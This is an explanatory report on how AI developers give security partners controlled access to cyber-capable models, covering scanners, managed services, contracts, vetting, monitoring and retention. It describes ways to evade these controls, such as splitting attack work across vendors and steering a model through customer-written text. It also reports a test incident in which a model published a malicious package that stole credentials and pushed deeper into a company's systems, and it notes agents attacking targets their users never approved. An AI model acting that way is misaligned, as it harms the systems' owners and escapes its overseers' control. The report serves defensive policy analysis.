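With only four fixed verdicts, a customer has very little room to steer the model, and one who hoped for an exploit would get a label. The evidence and the draft ticket carry more information. One planned feature is quite sensitive because the model would assess whether a control stops a whole class of attack technique or only the common public proof of concept. If it stops only the proof of concept, a reader learns that a variation might get through. Sophos has not announced a release date, so this describes a design rather than a product in use.

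Many of the other integrations OpenAI lists advise customers about their own systems. CrowdStrike's cloud product uses the models to assess risks and suggest repairs. Proofpoint's agent investigates incidents and recommends next steps, which a human controls. Cisco is still validating both Daybreak tiers in scanners that inspect add-ons for AI agents before a company trusts them.

Anthropic started later. In August, it said that many partners had already built security products on its Opus models and that it was working with them to add Mythos 5. It did not name a finished product and said the work was at an early stage. It also said that it and its partners have measures to verify that the model stays within its intended scope, but it did not describe them.

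### A managed service run by the partner's staff

A managed service can do riskier work because specialists operate the model. Unit 42, the research and consulting arm of Palo Alto Networks, uses OpenAI's models in a service called Frontier AI Exposure Analysis. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Putting OpenAI Cyber Models to Work for Defenders* (2026), Unit 42's experts direct the models to find weaknesses in a customer's systems, test whether an attacker could exploit them, and link them into complete attack paths. A program called a harness sends each task to the model that does it best. The experts add the company's own monitoring data and intelligence on attackers, and validate the findings.

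The customer gets a plan that prioritizes the repairs that would break the most important attack paths. Palo Alto Networks does not list exploits among the deliverables, although its staff have to attempt exploitation to do the work. Even without exploits, the plan is sensitive because anyone who obtained it would learn things about the customer that no public source contains. The company reports that 36% of the exposures it identified match no entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, often because they consist of several gaps that only matter together.

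*SentinelOne adds OpenAI GPT-5.6-Cyber to AI services* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a SentinelOne service that scans a customer's code repositories for common web flaws, planted malicious code, exposed passwords and keys, and risks from suppliers' software. If the scan finds a suspicious file, the service combines an analysis of its code with a record of what it does on an isolated machine. SentinelOne's offensive security analysts validate the findings, and the service aims to show the customer which flaws an attacker could realistically reach. A separate service searches the customer's monitoring data for risky gaps and signs of intrusion, and delivers findings ranked by how exploitable they are in practice. In September the OpenAI models and the new functions were still in private preview.

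CrowdStrike (2026) follows a similar pattern, running GPT-5.6 Cyber inside its own harness for approved defensive uses, with experts overseeing the work.

The customer of a managed service can still influence what it receives by talking to the staff. If a customer asks for the exploit behind a finding, the analyst decides whether to hand it over, based on their own judgement and the partner's rules. This is more flexible than a fixed interface, since the analyst can ask why the customer wants the exploit and notice when the answer makes no sense. It is also less predictable, because the customer may find a more obliging analyst.

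### A scanner that the developer runs

Anthropic runs the Claude Security scanner itself, without a partner, and moved its scans to Mythos 5 in August. Any company on the Claude Enterprise plan can use the public beta at the model's normal usage price. Anthropic's *Claude Security* confirms that the company needs no approval under the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic has released newer models since August, including the one announced in its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, and the manual no longer specifies which Mythos model does the scanning.

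The customer has little to do. In Anthropic's *Getting started with Claude Security*, which predates the switch to Mythos 5, the user chooses a repository, can narrow the scan to one branch or directory, and clicks to start. The newer version accepts up to eight repositories per project, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*. The customer can mark some of them as context, which Claude reads without reporting flaws in them. Claude first writes a threat model, which describes how the software is deployed, who can reach it and which risks its owner has accepted. It then runs a deep initial scan, and after that it checks new changes to the code.

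The customer can edit the threat model and add documents, such as a description of the system's architecture. Claude uses both to decide what to report and how severe each finding is. The customer does not write the instructions that start or guide the search.

Claude tries to refute each finding in several stages before releasing it. These checks remove false alarms but are not meant to remove dangerous detail, and the findings that remain are long. Each one gives the category, severity, file and lines, along with the evidence and guidance on a repair. Two further fields describe how an attacker would reach and exploit the flaw, and why Claude believes this, including the conditions the attack requires and its impact. The customer's own staff review the findings and must approve every patch. Anthropic does not mention its own staff reviewing individual findings.

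Anthropic does not use Mythos in the interactive parts of the service. A project's chat runs on a model that the customer's team picks from those its organisation allows. When a user clicks "Fix", a session opens in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and uses the organisation's existing models. Anthropic also offers a Claude Security plugin for people who want to run scans themselves, which uses the models their account already has.

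Like Claude Security, OpenAI's Codex Security examines repositories and produces reports with severity ratings, code locations, validation evidence and advice on repairs. According to OpenAI, developers run the Codex Security plugin inside Codex, where they can instruct the model themselves. Claude Security instead separates the reader of the report from the model that did the scan.

### One repository examined both ways

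Suppose an online shop's code doesn't check who is requesting an order, so a logged-in shopper can open other people's orders, with their names and addresses, by changing the order number. One engineer has direct access to a Mythos model through the Cyber Verification Program, and another uses Claude Security. The table shows what each engineer has at each stage of the work.

| Step | Engineer with direct access | Engineer with Claude Security |
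|---|---|---|
| Choosing the code | Any code the engineer gives the model | The repositories connected to the project |
| Giving instructions | The engineer's own, revised at any time | A choice of scope, an editable threat model and documents |
| Searching | The model's progress, including leads it abandons | No findings until the scan ends, after minutes or hours |
| Checking | Any test the model writes, and its result | Only the findings that survive Claude's own review |
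| Reporting | Answers to whatever the engineer asks | Severity, location, evidence, a description of the attack and advice on the repair |
| Repairing | A patch from the same Mythos model | A patch from a model the company already has |
| Going further | More questions, or an exploit if the tier permits it | No further instructions to Mythos |

By the reporting step, both engineers know which lines are at fault, how a dishonest shopper would exploit the mistake and how to fix it. For this flaw, the limit on outputs withholds almost nothing of value, because anyone with a browser and an account could carry out the attack from the description alone.

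A flaw that corrupts a program's memory is different because an attacker who knows where it is may still need a lot of skilled work to take control of the machine. The engineer with Claude Security can't get Mythos to do that work. Withholding an exploit therefore protects more when the exploit is harder to write.

The engineer with direct access can then ask the model whether the flaw can be combined with another, or give it somebody else's code. An engineer using Claude Security can instead pass the finding to a different model. Anthropic provides a connector that lets Claude and Claude Code read the findings so that a programmer can fix the flaws. Those models have their own safeguards, but a user could also copy a finding into a freely available model that has none.

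The plugin falls between these two cases. According to Anthropic's documentation, its report also includes an exploit scenario, impact, severity and recommendation for each finding. But the user can also instruct the model, so they can follow up on a finding.

### What each output reveals

Outputs range from a bare alert to a working exploit. The order below is approximate.

| Output | What a hostile reader learns | What the reader still lacks |
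|---|---|---|
| Alert | Something is wrong in a particular system | The cause |
| Severity rating | Which problem is worth pursuing | Where it is and how it works |
| Location of the flaw | Which lines of code to study | How to trigger the mistake |
| Patch | What the mistake was, and often what triggers it | A working attack, and a target without the patch |
| Evidence of exploitability | That an attack can succeed, and perhaps by what route | Reliable code that carries it out |
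| Working exploit | The attack itself | A vulnerable target within reach |

Anthropic's two examples of a "specific output", an alert and a patch, are far apart on this scale. A Claude Security finding goes further than either because it gives the severity, location and repair and explains how the attack works, but it does not include a working exploit.

Even a severity rating can help an intruder choose where to start if it appears with the name of a company's server. Claude Security reserves "Critical" for flaws that anyone can exploit over the network with no login, no action by a victim and no special conditions, and that let the attacker both read and change data.

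Evidence of exploitability is the hardest item to rank because the amount it reveals depends on its form. The label "Confirmed Exploitable" alone reveals less about a flaw than a patch does, while a step-by-step attack path reveals much more. The risk also depends on whose code contains the flaw and who already knows about it. A patch for a mistake in the shop's private code endangers only the shop, but if the mistake is in a shared library and not yet known, the patch endangers everyone who uses that library.

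Two benchmarks that OpenAI reported in June give a rough idea of how much harder it is for a model to exploit a flaw than to reproduce it. The general-purpose GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities, and 25.95% on ExploitGym, which requires a working exploit. The permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% and 39.5%, respectively. The comparison is loose because the two tests use different tasks, but it fits the experience of human attackers that confirming a flaw is easier than exploiting it. OpenAI has since rebuilt its version of ExploitGym, so these scores may not be comparable with those of its later cyber models.

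The amount of detail the model gets about the flaw probably matters too. OpenAI considers ExploitBench, another exploit-writing test, harder than ExploitGym, partly because it gives the model less of this information. But ExploitBench also leaves more of the target's protections on, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the added difficulty comes from the missing information.

On this evidence, withholding the exploit holds back an attacker who has no strong model of their own. The benefit will shrink as widely available models get better at writing exploits, because the customer can then use one of them to turn a finding into an exploit.

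### Where the limit on outputs weakens

A patch reveals the flaw it repairs. For example, if the new code checks the length of a message before copying it, the old code evidently didn't, and an attacker knows to send a message that is too long. In Anthropic's N-day study, Mythos Preview built exploits from Firefox patches. Defenders also compare old and new code. According to OpenAI, its partner TrendAI applies the models to patches and research on known flaws so that it can warn customers sooner.

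The obvious countermeasure is to show a patch only to the code's owner until users can install it. This works well for the shop's private code but less well for the open-source libraries that commercial programs usually contain, because a customer who scans one may be the first outsider to learn of a flaw in it. A responsible customer would report the flaw to the library's maintainers, but Anthropic's manual contains no procedure for this. The N-day study measured the danger of patches but did not test whether restricting who sees them reduces that danger.

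A customer could also submit code that belongs to somebody else. An attacker could give a scanner a competitor's stolen code, or a popular open-source program in which a new flaw would be valuable. Anthropic's terms forbid this by letting customers scan only code that they own and have the necessary rights to scan. The wording seems to make an exception for open-source code in the company's own codebase.

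Anthropic backs the rule with technical checks. For code hosted on GitHub, an owner has to install Anthropic's app and grant it access to the repositories, and each user must connect an account that belongs to the same GitHub organisation. For code hosted elsewhere, the customer supplies the repository's address and an access token. These checks show that the customer controls a copy of the code but not who owns it, because anyone with a copy can put it in their own repository.

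The Enterprise plan deters some misuse, since the customer is a paying organisation. Claude Security does not support zero data retention, so Anthropic may keep data to deal with policy violations. Retained data can help an investigation but does not stop a scan. Anthropic reports no test of how often its checks would catch borrowed or stolen code.

The other two forms make this kind of misuse harder. In a managed service, analysts can ask for proof of ownership and may notice that a client's code carries another firm's name. Exploit Path Verification needs data on a company's machines, protection settings and user privileges, which an outsider would struggle to supply for a victim's network. These advantages are inferred from how the services work, and neither Sophos nor the firms that offer managed services have published a test of them.

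Text that the customer writes is another weak point, because it can restore some of the customer's ability to steer the model. In Claude Security, the threat model and added documents are free text, and they influence what Mythos reports. The project chat has an indirect influence, because a customer who disagrees with a finding can explain why there and ask Claude to update the threat model, which Mythos then uses in later scans. Mythos also reads the comments in the code it scans.

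Anthropic intends these inputs to affect only which flaws Claude reports and how it rates them. Customers need them because a scanner that isn't told a server is unreachable from the internet will overrate that server's flaws. But a language model doesn't strictly separate information from instructions, so a hostile customer might also try to influence the content of a finding. A product can reduce this risk by not letting customers converse with the strongest model, as Claude Security mostly does, and by limiting outputs to a fixed set, such as Sophos' four verdicts. A separate program can also check each output before the customer sees it. Anthropic says checks on the model's scope exist for partners' products, but has published no results on how well these checks resist a determined customer.

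Penetration testers pose a different problem, because an honest tester may need the exploit. The client pays to find out whether an intruder could get in, and the tester shows this by breaking in. Daybreak Blue is often not enough for this work because, as OpenAI acknowledges, GPT-5.6 Sol still refuses some requests to attack live systems.

One solution is to give professional testers direct access through the upper tiers and rely on vetting. The other is to let a partner's staff run the exploit and give the client only the evidence and a repair plan, as Unit 42 does. The client then loses some independence, because without the exploit it has to ask the partner to test the repair.

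The published evidence on this work is mostly about how useful the model is. The chief technology officer of SpecterOps, a testing firm in OpenAI's programme, told OpenAI that GPT-5.6 Cyber took less than a day to complete some research tasks that earlier models had failed to complete in weeks. OpenAI's 95% completion rate for the model measures how often it complies with requests. Neither result shows whether a partner can keep the exploits it creates from reaching its customers or an intruder in its own network.

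## How partners are vetted, bound by contract and monitored

Mediated access makes the partner responsible for decisions that a direct user would otherwise make, so its safety depends on which firms the developer approves, what terms those firms must accept, and whether anyone would notice if they broke those terms. OpenAI and Anthropic have published a good deal about this, though more about organisations that use the models on their own systems than about partners that use them for customers.

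### From application to launch

A vendor that wants to join OpenAI's Daybreak Defense Network fills in an interest form, which does not guarantee a place in the programme or access to a model. If OpenAI thinks the vendor's plans suit the programme, it contacts the vendor. The vendor then builds and tests its product or service, including the safeguards, with help from OpenAI's engineers, and launches it.

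The joint work lets OpenAI see how a product would handle a hostile customer before the product has any customers. But OpenAI doesn't publish the standard a product must meet to launch, and the vendor seems to have some control over the pace of the rollout. The security company Check Point said it would start with tightly controlled defensive uses and add others as protections against misuse proved effective (Millares, 2026, *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cyber Program with New Tools*).

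Partners use the same two access tiers as other vetted users, so they probably go through the same checks on organisations, which OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes. After an organisation submits an intake form, the company Persona emails the organisation's contact to carry out a "Know Your Business" check, which verifies the business. OpenAI then decides whether the organisation is eligible and suitable, and may ask about its security skills and planned defensive work. The person who signs the form must attest that the answers are accurate and that they have authority to sign.

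OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that these measures will not prevent all misuse. These checks can show that a firm is genuine and competent, but a partner also has to judge its own customers. OpenAI's published questions do not cover how an applicant would do that, presumably because OpenAI wrote them for organisations that use the models internally.

To get Anthropic's approval, a vendor must first qualify for a tier of the Cyber Verification Program, which by default covers only work on the vendor's own systems. The vendor then registers each service or product it sells separately, and Anthropic aims to decide within about a week. The application for a managed service must explain how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive. It must also name a security contact and a company officer who signs off on it.

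Anthropic accepts a managed service only if the partner's staff review everything the customer gets. It also accepts "constrained products", in which customers can neither direct the model nor see its raw output. These can be used only for the defensive work that the lowest tier permits. Anthropic states no such limit for managed services, which fits the idea that riskier work needs a specialist to operate the model. Products whose customers can prompt the model are not yet eligible. A vendor that serves customers without approval can be removed from the program.

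### The addendum, clause by clause

The most detailed public contract is the Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum, which OpenAI adds to its ordinary business agreement when it approves an organisation for direct access. OpenAI now calls the Trusted Access for Cyber programme Daybreak Access. In the addendum, "Customer" means the approved organisation, not the buyer of a partner's service.

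Under clause 1, the organisation guarantees that its answers on the intake form are true and must tell OpenAI about any material change. A false answer or an unreported change is a material breach. This gives OpenAI some protection if, for example, the organisation changes its line of work after approval.

Clause 2 limits use to legitimate, defensive and authorised security work by the organisation's own personnel. Clause 3 bans "Cyber Abuse", which includes unauthorised access, exploitation, stealing passwords or data, and helping sanctioned entities. It exempts authorised testing, malware analysis and similar work, provided that the activity doesn't enable real harm, target live systems without permission or give someone practical help with abuse. The same exploit can therefore be legitimate or abusive depending on whether the user has permission to run it on a particular company's server.

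Clause 4 ties access to three credentials: the organisation's ID, its API keys (secret codes that let a program use the model) and the IDs of specific users that OpenAI has approved. The organisation may give access only to staff who need it, and it is responsible for everything that happens under those credentials. It may not share the credentials with third parties, and it needs OpenAI's express written consent to share or sell access to the models' capabilities. It must notify OpenAI immediately if it knows of or reasonably suspects misuse.

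This duty to report is important because it covers things OpenAI can't see, such as an employee using an approved account for a private job. But a firm could lose its access over what it reports, so some firms will hesitate, and the addendum doesn't promise leniency to those that come forward.

Clause 5 lets OpenAI take any action it considers necessary, "in its sole discretion", to protect its services or business. It can suspend or end access without a refund, ask for more documents or impose new conditions, and it does not have to prove misuse first.

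Clause 6 requires the organisation to indemnify OpenAI if someone uses the credentials in breach of the addendum. The organisation must cover what OpenAI has to pay to a third party, including reasonable legal fees. Suppose an analyst at an approved firm breaks into a company that never agreed to a test. If that company sues OpenAI and wins, the firm has to reimburse OpenAI. The clause refers to "any use" of the credentials, so it probably also applies when an intruder has stolen them.

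Clause 6 removes the limits on liability in OpenAI's services agreement for everything in the addendum, not only for the indemnity. Government bodies are exempt if the law prohibits them from agreeing to the clause. Unlimited liability gives a large vendor a strong reason to control its staff, but a small consultancy can only pay what it has. The clause settles which company bears the loss if a victim succeeds in a claim against OpenAI, but it gives the victim no claim of its own.

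### Why partners need an exception

OpenAI's ordinary business terms let companies build its models into applications they offer to the public. For Daybreak, OpenAI bans companies from reselling access, passing other people's requests through their own accounts (proxying), and building the model into products that others use (embedding). Without this ban, one approved company could open the model to thousands of people whom OpenAI never vetted.

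The ban also rules out almost everything a partner does. A scanner with the model inside it is a form of embedding. OpenAI's onboarding guide excludes managed services too, because it limits Daybreak to internal work and rules out "externally offered security services". Managed services look easier to fit within clause 2, since only the consultancy's own staff use the model and the client has agreed to the test. OpenAI sends firms that want to serve outsiders to its partner programme, where the written consent in clause 4 becomes relevant.

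The sentence could be read either way, but it seems to mean that a partner may sell the model's capabilities with consent but may not share its credentials even with consent. This reading matches OpenAI's announcement in August that access to the models stays with the partner and does not pass to the customer.

In April 2026, OpenAI promised to bring Trusted Access to governments "at every level", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies*. The additional terms for government access allow only defensive work that supports an approved government mission, a government environment or infrastructure that a government has validated as protected. They forbid offensive operations. They also forbid resale, proxying, embedding, commercial product development and general corporate security, and unlike clause 4, they include no exception for written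 consent.

Contractors and vendors may use government access only for the approved government work. OpenAI gives no reason for this stricter rule, but contractors' other clients may explain it. A security firm that protects a ministry's network may also have hundreds of private clients, and OpenAI learns nothing about them by approving the firm because of the ministry's mission. To serve those clients with the same models, the firm would presumably have to join the partner programme as well.

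Much of the partner contract is not public. OpenAI does not appear to have published its partner agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether partners accept the same unlimited liability or must check their customers' identity or keep logs. Anthropic requires a vendor to accept a Cyber Defender Partner Addendum with each product or service it registers, but its public guide includes only the document's name. Google does not appear to have published partner terms for its Fairwind Program. The "Advanced AI Safety Addendum" on Google Cloud is for organisations that use Anthropic's Claude there, and they must also turn on data sharing with Anthropic.

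### Proving that the owner agreed to a test

A model's developer can't tell from a request whether the target's owner has consented to a test. The developer sees an address or a piece of code and the user's claim that the test is allowed, so somebody has to check that claim outside the conversation.

For source code, the tester usually checks whether the customer can connect the repository from an account that controls it. As with Anthropic's own scanner, this shows that the customer controls a copy of the code, not that they own it. For a website, the customer can prove control of the domain by adding a string chosen by the tester to its public DNS records. This check is also incomplete, because the server behind the domain may belong to a hosting company.

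Anthropic uses a similar check on applicants who reach Claude through a cloud service. They must run a command in their cloud account to prove they administer it. A partner could ask its customers for the same kind of proof before testing their cloud systems, but Anthropic does not say it requires this.

Work on live systems normally also needs a signed testing agreement. A useful one lists the systems and dates, the techniques the tester may use, and someone to call if a system fails. Someone with authority over the systems should sign it, but it can be hard to establish who that is when a company rents its servers or relies on a supplier's software.

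Anthropic asks some testing teams to confirm they have permission to test and to provide samples of recent work, which helps it judge the applicants. Its guide doesn't describe collecting an agreement for every later test, so Anthropic relies on the firm to keep asking for permission. A company that hires outside testers can't share its access with them, because the testing firm has to apply for itself.

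The partner can configure its network so that the machine running the model reaches only the systems covered by the agreement, since permission at the start doesn't keep the model within bounds during the work. Anthropic requires controls on outgoing connections for its two upper tiers. OpenAI lets the partner and its customer set the limits of each job.

### What each party can see

Neither developer has published a logging standard for partners. The table lists what each party could record, judging from how the arrangements work.

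| Party | What it can record | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Requests and answers under the partner's account, and the project or key they came from, if it keeps this data | Who the partner's customer is, and whether that customer owns the target |
| Partner | The customer's identity, the agreed scope, the staff involved, the model's actions and the results delivered | Related requests that reach the developer through other partners |
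| Customer | The traffic that a test causes on its own systems, and the findings it receives | The instructions behind those findings, and the partner's work for others |

This division is a problem because, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports, requests that look like ordinary research one at a time can reveal an attempted attack when read together. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) warns that bad actors can probe safeguards repeatedly, coordinate across accounts or disguise threats as routine research.

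Routing use through partners can also make it harder to notice when a hostile buyer splits work among vendors. Such a buyer could get an innocent-looking part from each of three vendors. Each vendor would know the buyer's name but see only one ordinary job. The developer would handle all three jobs, but they would arrive under three respected companies' accounts, mixed with many other customers' requests, so the developer would have no obvious reason to connect them.

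The partner could add a code for each customer to its requests, so that the developer could follow one customer's work without learning the customer's name. This would help the developer notice a customer who spreads an attack over many small requests to a single partner. To link the same customer across several partners, they would all need to derive the code in the same way, for example from a company registration number, and a hostile buyer could still register more than one company. The addendum doesn't require anything like this. Its main formal channel is the duty to report suspected misuse, which works only if the partner suspects something.

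Anthropic does not say whether it and its partners share findings from their abuse-prevention measures. A partner may also be reluctant to name its clients to a developer that sells its own security tools.

The developer can avoid the problem by vetting end users itself. Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards* describes how this works in Cursor, a third-party programming tool that lets users work with Anthropic's Claude. An organisation applies through Cursor, but Anthropic reviews the application and sets the terms. Any agreement is between Anthropic and that organisation, and Cursor takes on none of Anthropic's obligations. Anthropic therefore knows who is sending the requests. But every organisation has to qualify, so this route doesn't help a hospital that couldn't qualify and bought a partner's service for that reason.

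### Data retention

Monitoring for misuse across requests requires storing them. Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention rule for business customers who use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). It also requires retention for everyone in the Cyber Verification Program, but organisations with an existing exemption for its Fable or Mythos models may go without it for internal use. A partner's constrained product must have retention switched on. That makes sense because Anthropic hasn't vetted the product's customers and needs another way to detect misuse.

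Under the rule, a company those customers may never have dealt with holds records about their systems. A security partner's requests can contain its customer's private code, network layout and unfixed flaws, so stored requests would be valuable to a thief. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control, through a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but has not yet made it generally available.

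OpenAI handles zero data retention separately from Daybreak approval, and an organisation has to request it for the particular account and service it will use. In August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, an automated system that looks for patterns across related requests without showing them to OpenAI's staff. The content stays on the approved organisation's infrastructure or, in a version still in development at the time, on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys the organisation controls. If the system detects a risk, OpenAI learns only the type of activity and its severity. OpenAI now generally requires the system for projects that use GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention.

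This protects confidential code much better than keeping it with the developer. But when OpenAI receives a warning about a partner, the partner holds the evidence and decides whether to share it. This works well for a false alarm, because the partner can explain what its analyst was doing, but less well if the analyst is the problem or an intruder controls the partner's systems. OpenAI can still suspend the account based on the warning alone, without knowing exactly what happened.

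It is also unclear how much the system helps when a buyer uses several partners. OpenAI said it built the system partly because of coordination across accounts, but did not explain in the August preview whether it can connect requests when different organisations hold their content.

### Who inside the partner can reach the model

A developer approves a company, but people and programs inside the company use the model. The opinion article *The waitlist is not the control* (Kale, 2026) argues that restricted access is only the vendor's process for admitting organisations, not a control within them. A large consultancy may pass every check and still let the wrong employee use the model.

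The developers have since built some internal controls into their products. For example, an administrator can enable Daybreak for particular people or projects. OpenAI used to ask organisations to set aside a whole account or workspace for internal security work, but a company can now also keep Daybreak in one project while its other projects serve the public. Red users must sign in through their employer's central login system, and GPT-6 Cyber by default accepts programs' requests only from approved network addresses.

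Similarly, Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* explains that approval takes effect only in the workspaces that an administrator selects. In the two upper tiers, every administrator of the organisation counts towards the limit on users, and if the organisation exceeds that limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. Organisations on the cheaper Team plan are eligible only for the lowest tier, Defense Access, but approval gives access to every user, whether or not they do security work.

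API keys are a particular weakness because anyone who copies one may be able to use it, and a key doesn't show who is behind a request. Anthropic lets users with Defense Access keep keys that expire within seven days until 15 December 2026, after which it will not allow any. The upper tiers already require organisations to turn keys off in Anthropic's console. Programs have to prove their identity with short-lived credentials instead.

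These controls address part of Kale's objection, because they let a company restrict access to a few people and limit the damage from a stolen key. But the company's own administrator still decides who those people are. Anthropic also relies on applicants to attest that they have the required protections, such as background checks for the upper tiers, and its guide doesn't describe an inspection.

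A list of approved users is also more informative for a managed service, where identifiable analysts sign in to use the model, than for a product, where software sends the requests automatically. The people with the most influence over a product's use of the model are the engineers who write its instructions or can change its output filters. Neither developer's public rules explain how a partner should control changes to that software after launch.

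### How a partner loses access

Anthropic may review, narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. This right is somewhat more limited than OpenAI's, which covers any action OpenAI considers necessary. Narrowing access could be useful with partners because Anthropic approves each product and service separately, so it could in principle stop one without stopping the rest.

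OpenAI's handling of individual users gives some idea of how it enforces its rules. A user who turns off the required account protections can lose approval, and turning them back on does not restore it. The user has to verify their identity again and reapply, and OpenAI's support staff cannot override a verification decision. Vetting can also go wrong on the developer's side. OpenAI withdrew Daybreak Blue access from some individuals after correcting a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and let those users reapply, without promising to approve them, but did not explain the fault.

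Suspending a partner has wider effects than suspending an individual, because the partner's customers lose whatever part of the service depends on the model. A developer that suspects an account has been stolen has good reason to suspend it at once, even if a hospital is relying on the partner during an incident. Neither company's public rules require notice to a partner's customers or help in moving them to another provider. A customer that can't do without the service would need its contract with the partner to cover what happens if the model becomes unavailable.

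## How misuse and accidents can still happen

Vetting, contracts and monitoring make it less likely that a partner's access leads to an attack, but harm is still possible in several ways. The customer may be dishonest. Someone at the partner, or a thief with a stolen login, may use the model for their own purposes. An intruder may steal the partner's records of unfixed flaws or copy the model from the developer. The model can also attack the wrong target while an honest user is running it, which caused most of the well-documented incidents of 2026.

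### A dishonest customer

A customer could ask a partner to examine software or a network that belongs to someone else, then use the findings to build an attack. Partners can make this harder by requiring proof of ownership and limiting the outputs customers receive. In a managed service, analysts can also question the customer.

The developer can also make the model stricter with suspicious users. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. This is harder to apply to a partner, because many customers share its account, and restricting the whole account over one of them would also give the honest customers worse service.

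The incident reports that Anthropic, AISI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published in the summer of 2026 contain no case of a partner's customer using the partner's findings to carry out an attack. This is weak evidence that it has not happened, because the three organisations were investigating their own tests and security, and the partner programmes were only a few months old. Such a case would also be hard to recognise, because a company that finds an intruder on its server usually can't tell whether the intruder learned of the flaw from a partner's report, another model or a person.

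### Insiders and stolen credentials

Anyone who signs in as one of a partner's analysts gets direct access to the model, without the limits on outputs that apply to customers. An analyst might use that access for private work, lend the login to a friend or have it stolen.

In April 2026, someone reportedly gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview through the environment of one of Anthropic's outside vendors. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating the report, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. It had detected no breach beyond that environment and no compromise of its own systems.

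Bloomberg reported the rest of the story, citing a person familiar with the matter and documents it had seen. According to SiliconANGLE's (2026) summary, a small group from a private online forum gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. The group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that did evaluations for Anthropic. Bloomberg's source said the group then used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity.

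This was not a failure of mediated access, because the contractor was not selling security services and the partner programmes did not exist yet. But a partner's analysts hold the same kind of login. If the group did stay away from security work, a misuse classifier would have had little to flag. To catch a borrowed login, the developer or the partner must also check who is signing in and from where.

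METR (2026) describes in detail how attackers stole one of its API keys in March 2026 and used it for three weeks before METR traced the problem. The attackers used about $600,000 worth of credits, which a developer had given METR for free. The key worked only for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

METR did have security controls, which it had described a month earlier. They included phishing-resistant logins, restrictions on which devices could connect, and a check on each request to a model. But the stolen key was outside these controls, in an AI-written app with a faulty login check on a researcher's personal cloud machine. METR overlooked the extra traffic because its evaluations routinely use the models heavily and produce strange errors. It also was not billed for this use and could not set a spending limit on the key. A thief's use could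 go unnoticed in a security partner's traffic too, since a large scan for flaws can run for days.

In May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it and may have been looking for access to frontier models. The attackers used AI agents to search its public systems for weaknesses and tried to phish its staff. METR found no sign that they obtained non-public data. The hackers' motive is uncertain, but the tip suggests that criminals may already see approved organisations as a way to reach restricted models.

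A thief who gained access to GPT-6 Astra without its safeguards would get more help with breaking into systems than with staying hidden. In Irregular's tests of individual skills, the model averaged 100% on network attacks and vulnerability research but 52% on evasion, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular concluded that offensive use could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, although the model did not successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI's later result on its hardened range gives reason to doubt that this limit will hold.

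METR responded by adding spending alerts where it could, monitoring for unusual key use and shortening the life of credentials. Anthropic's move away from long-lived keys addresses the same weakness. These measures do less to stop misuse by an employee with a valid login. To guard against that, a partner needs logs that the employee cannot change and a second person to review sensitive jobs.

### Stores of unfixed flaws

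An intruder who breaches a partner may not need the model, because the partner's files can describe weaknesses in many customers' systems. The files can also include evidence that an attack would work, and sometimes the exploit the partner's analysts wrote to prove it.

The size of this store depends on how fast the partner finds flaws and how long repairs take. Suppose a partner confirms 20 serious flaws a day and the average repair takes 30 days. The partner then holds about 600 unfixed flaws at any time (20 × 30). If a better model doubles the rate of discovery but repair time stays the same, the store grows to 1,200. OpenAI's Linux project is an extreme example of finding flaws faster than they are fixed. It temporarily left the company holding more than 800 working exploits without a finished fix.

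A partner can also end up with flaws it wasn't looking for. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, the model also discovered and used two zero-days. A partner that only wants to know whether a customer's known flaws are exploitable could similarly end up with an unknown flaw in software that millions of people use.

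Attackers can break into security companies too, and the tools these companies use to handle hostile code are an obvious way in. In one of Anthropic's 2026 test incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and a security company's scanner installed it to check it for malware. The package ran on the scanner and stole credentials, which the model used to get further into the company's systems.

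Filing mistakes can have a similar effect. METR discovered that a database meant only for results from less sensitive models also contained some sensitive model data, and that a bug in a public website could have exposed that data. An outside researcher reported the bug, and METR found no indication that the attackers had exploited it. A partner could similarly misfile information about a customer's unfixed flaws.

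The summer's incident reports describe no theft of a partner's store of AI-found flaws. This offers only limited reassurance, because a thief has good reason to keep quiet, since the flaws become less useful once the owners know to fix them. A partner can limit the damage from a theft by encrypting each customer's findings separately, storing exploits apart from the names of the systems they affect, and deleting the details after a repair. It must keep the exploit until it has tested whether the repair worked.

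### Theft of the model from the developer

A thief who copied a model's weights could run the model without an account, a misuse classifier or logging, and could train it to refuse less. The developer could not switch off the copy. Running a large model takes a lot of computing power, so a state or a well-funded criminal group is a more likely thief than a lone hacker.

Anthropic decided in the spring that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, which makes it harder to steal a very large file. It temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Because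 this is the company's own description of its defences, outsiders can learn little from it about how well they would withstand an attack.

The reports by Anthropic, AISI and METR include no cases of stolen model weights. Again, this is weak evidence that no theft has happened, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the developer might never notice.

### Models that act outside their authorised scope

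An AI agent works towards a goal over many steps, and if its intended approach fails, it may try an attack that its user never approved. Checking the user's identity and intentions does not prevent such an attack, because the user did not choose it.

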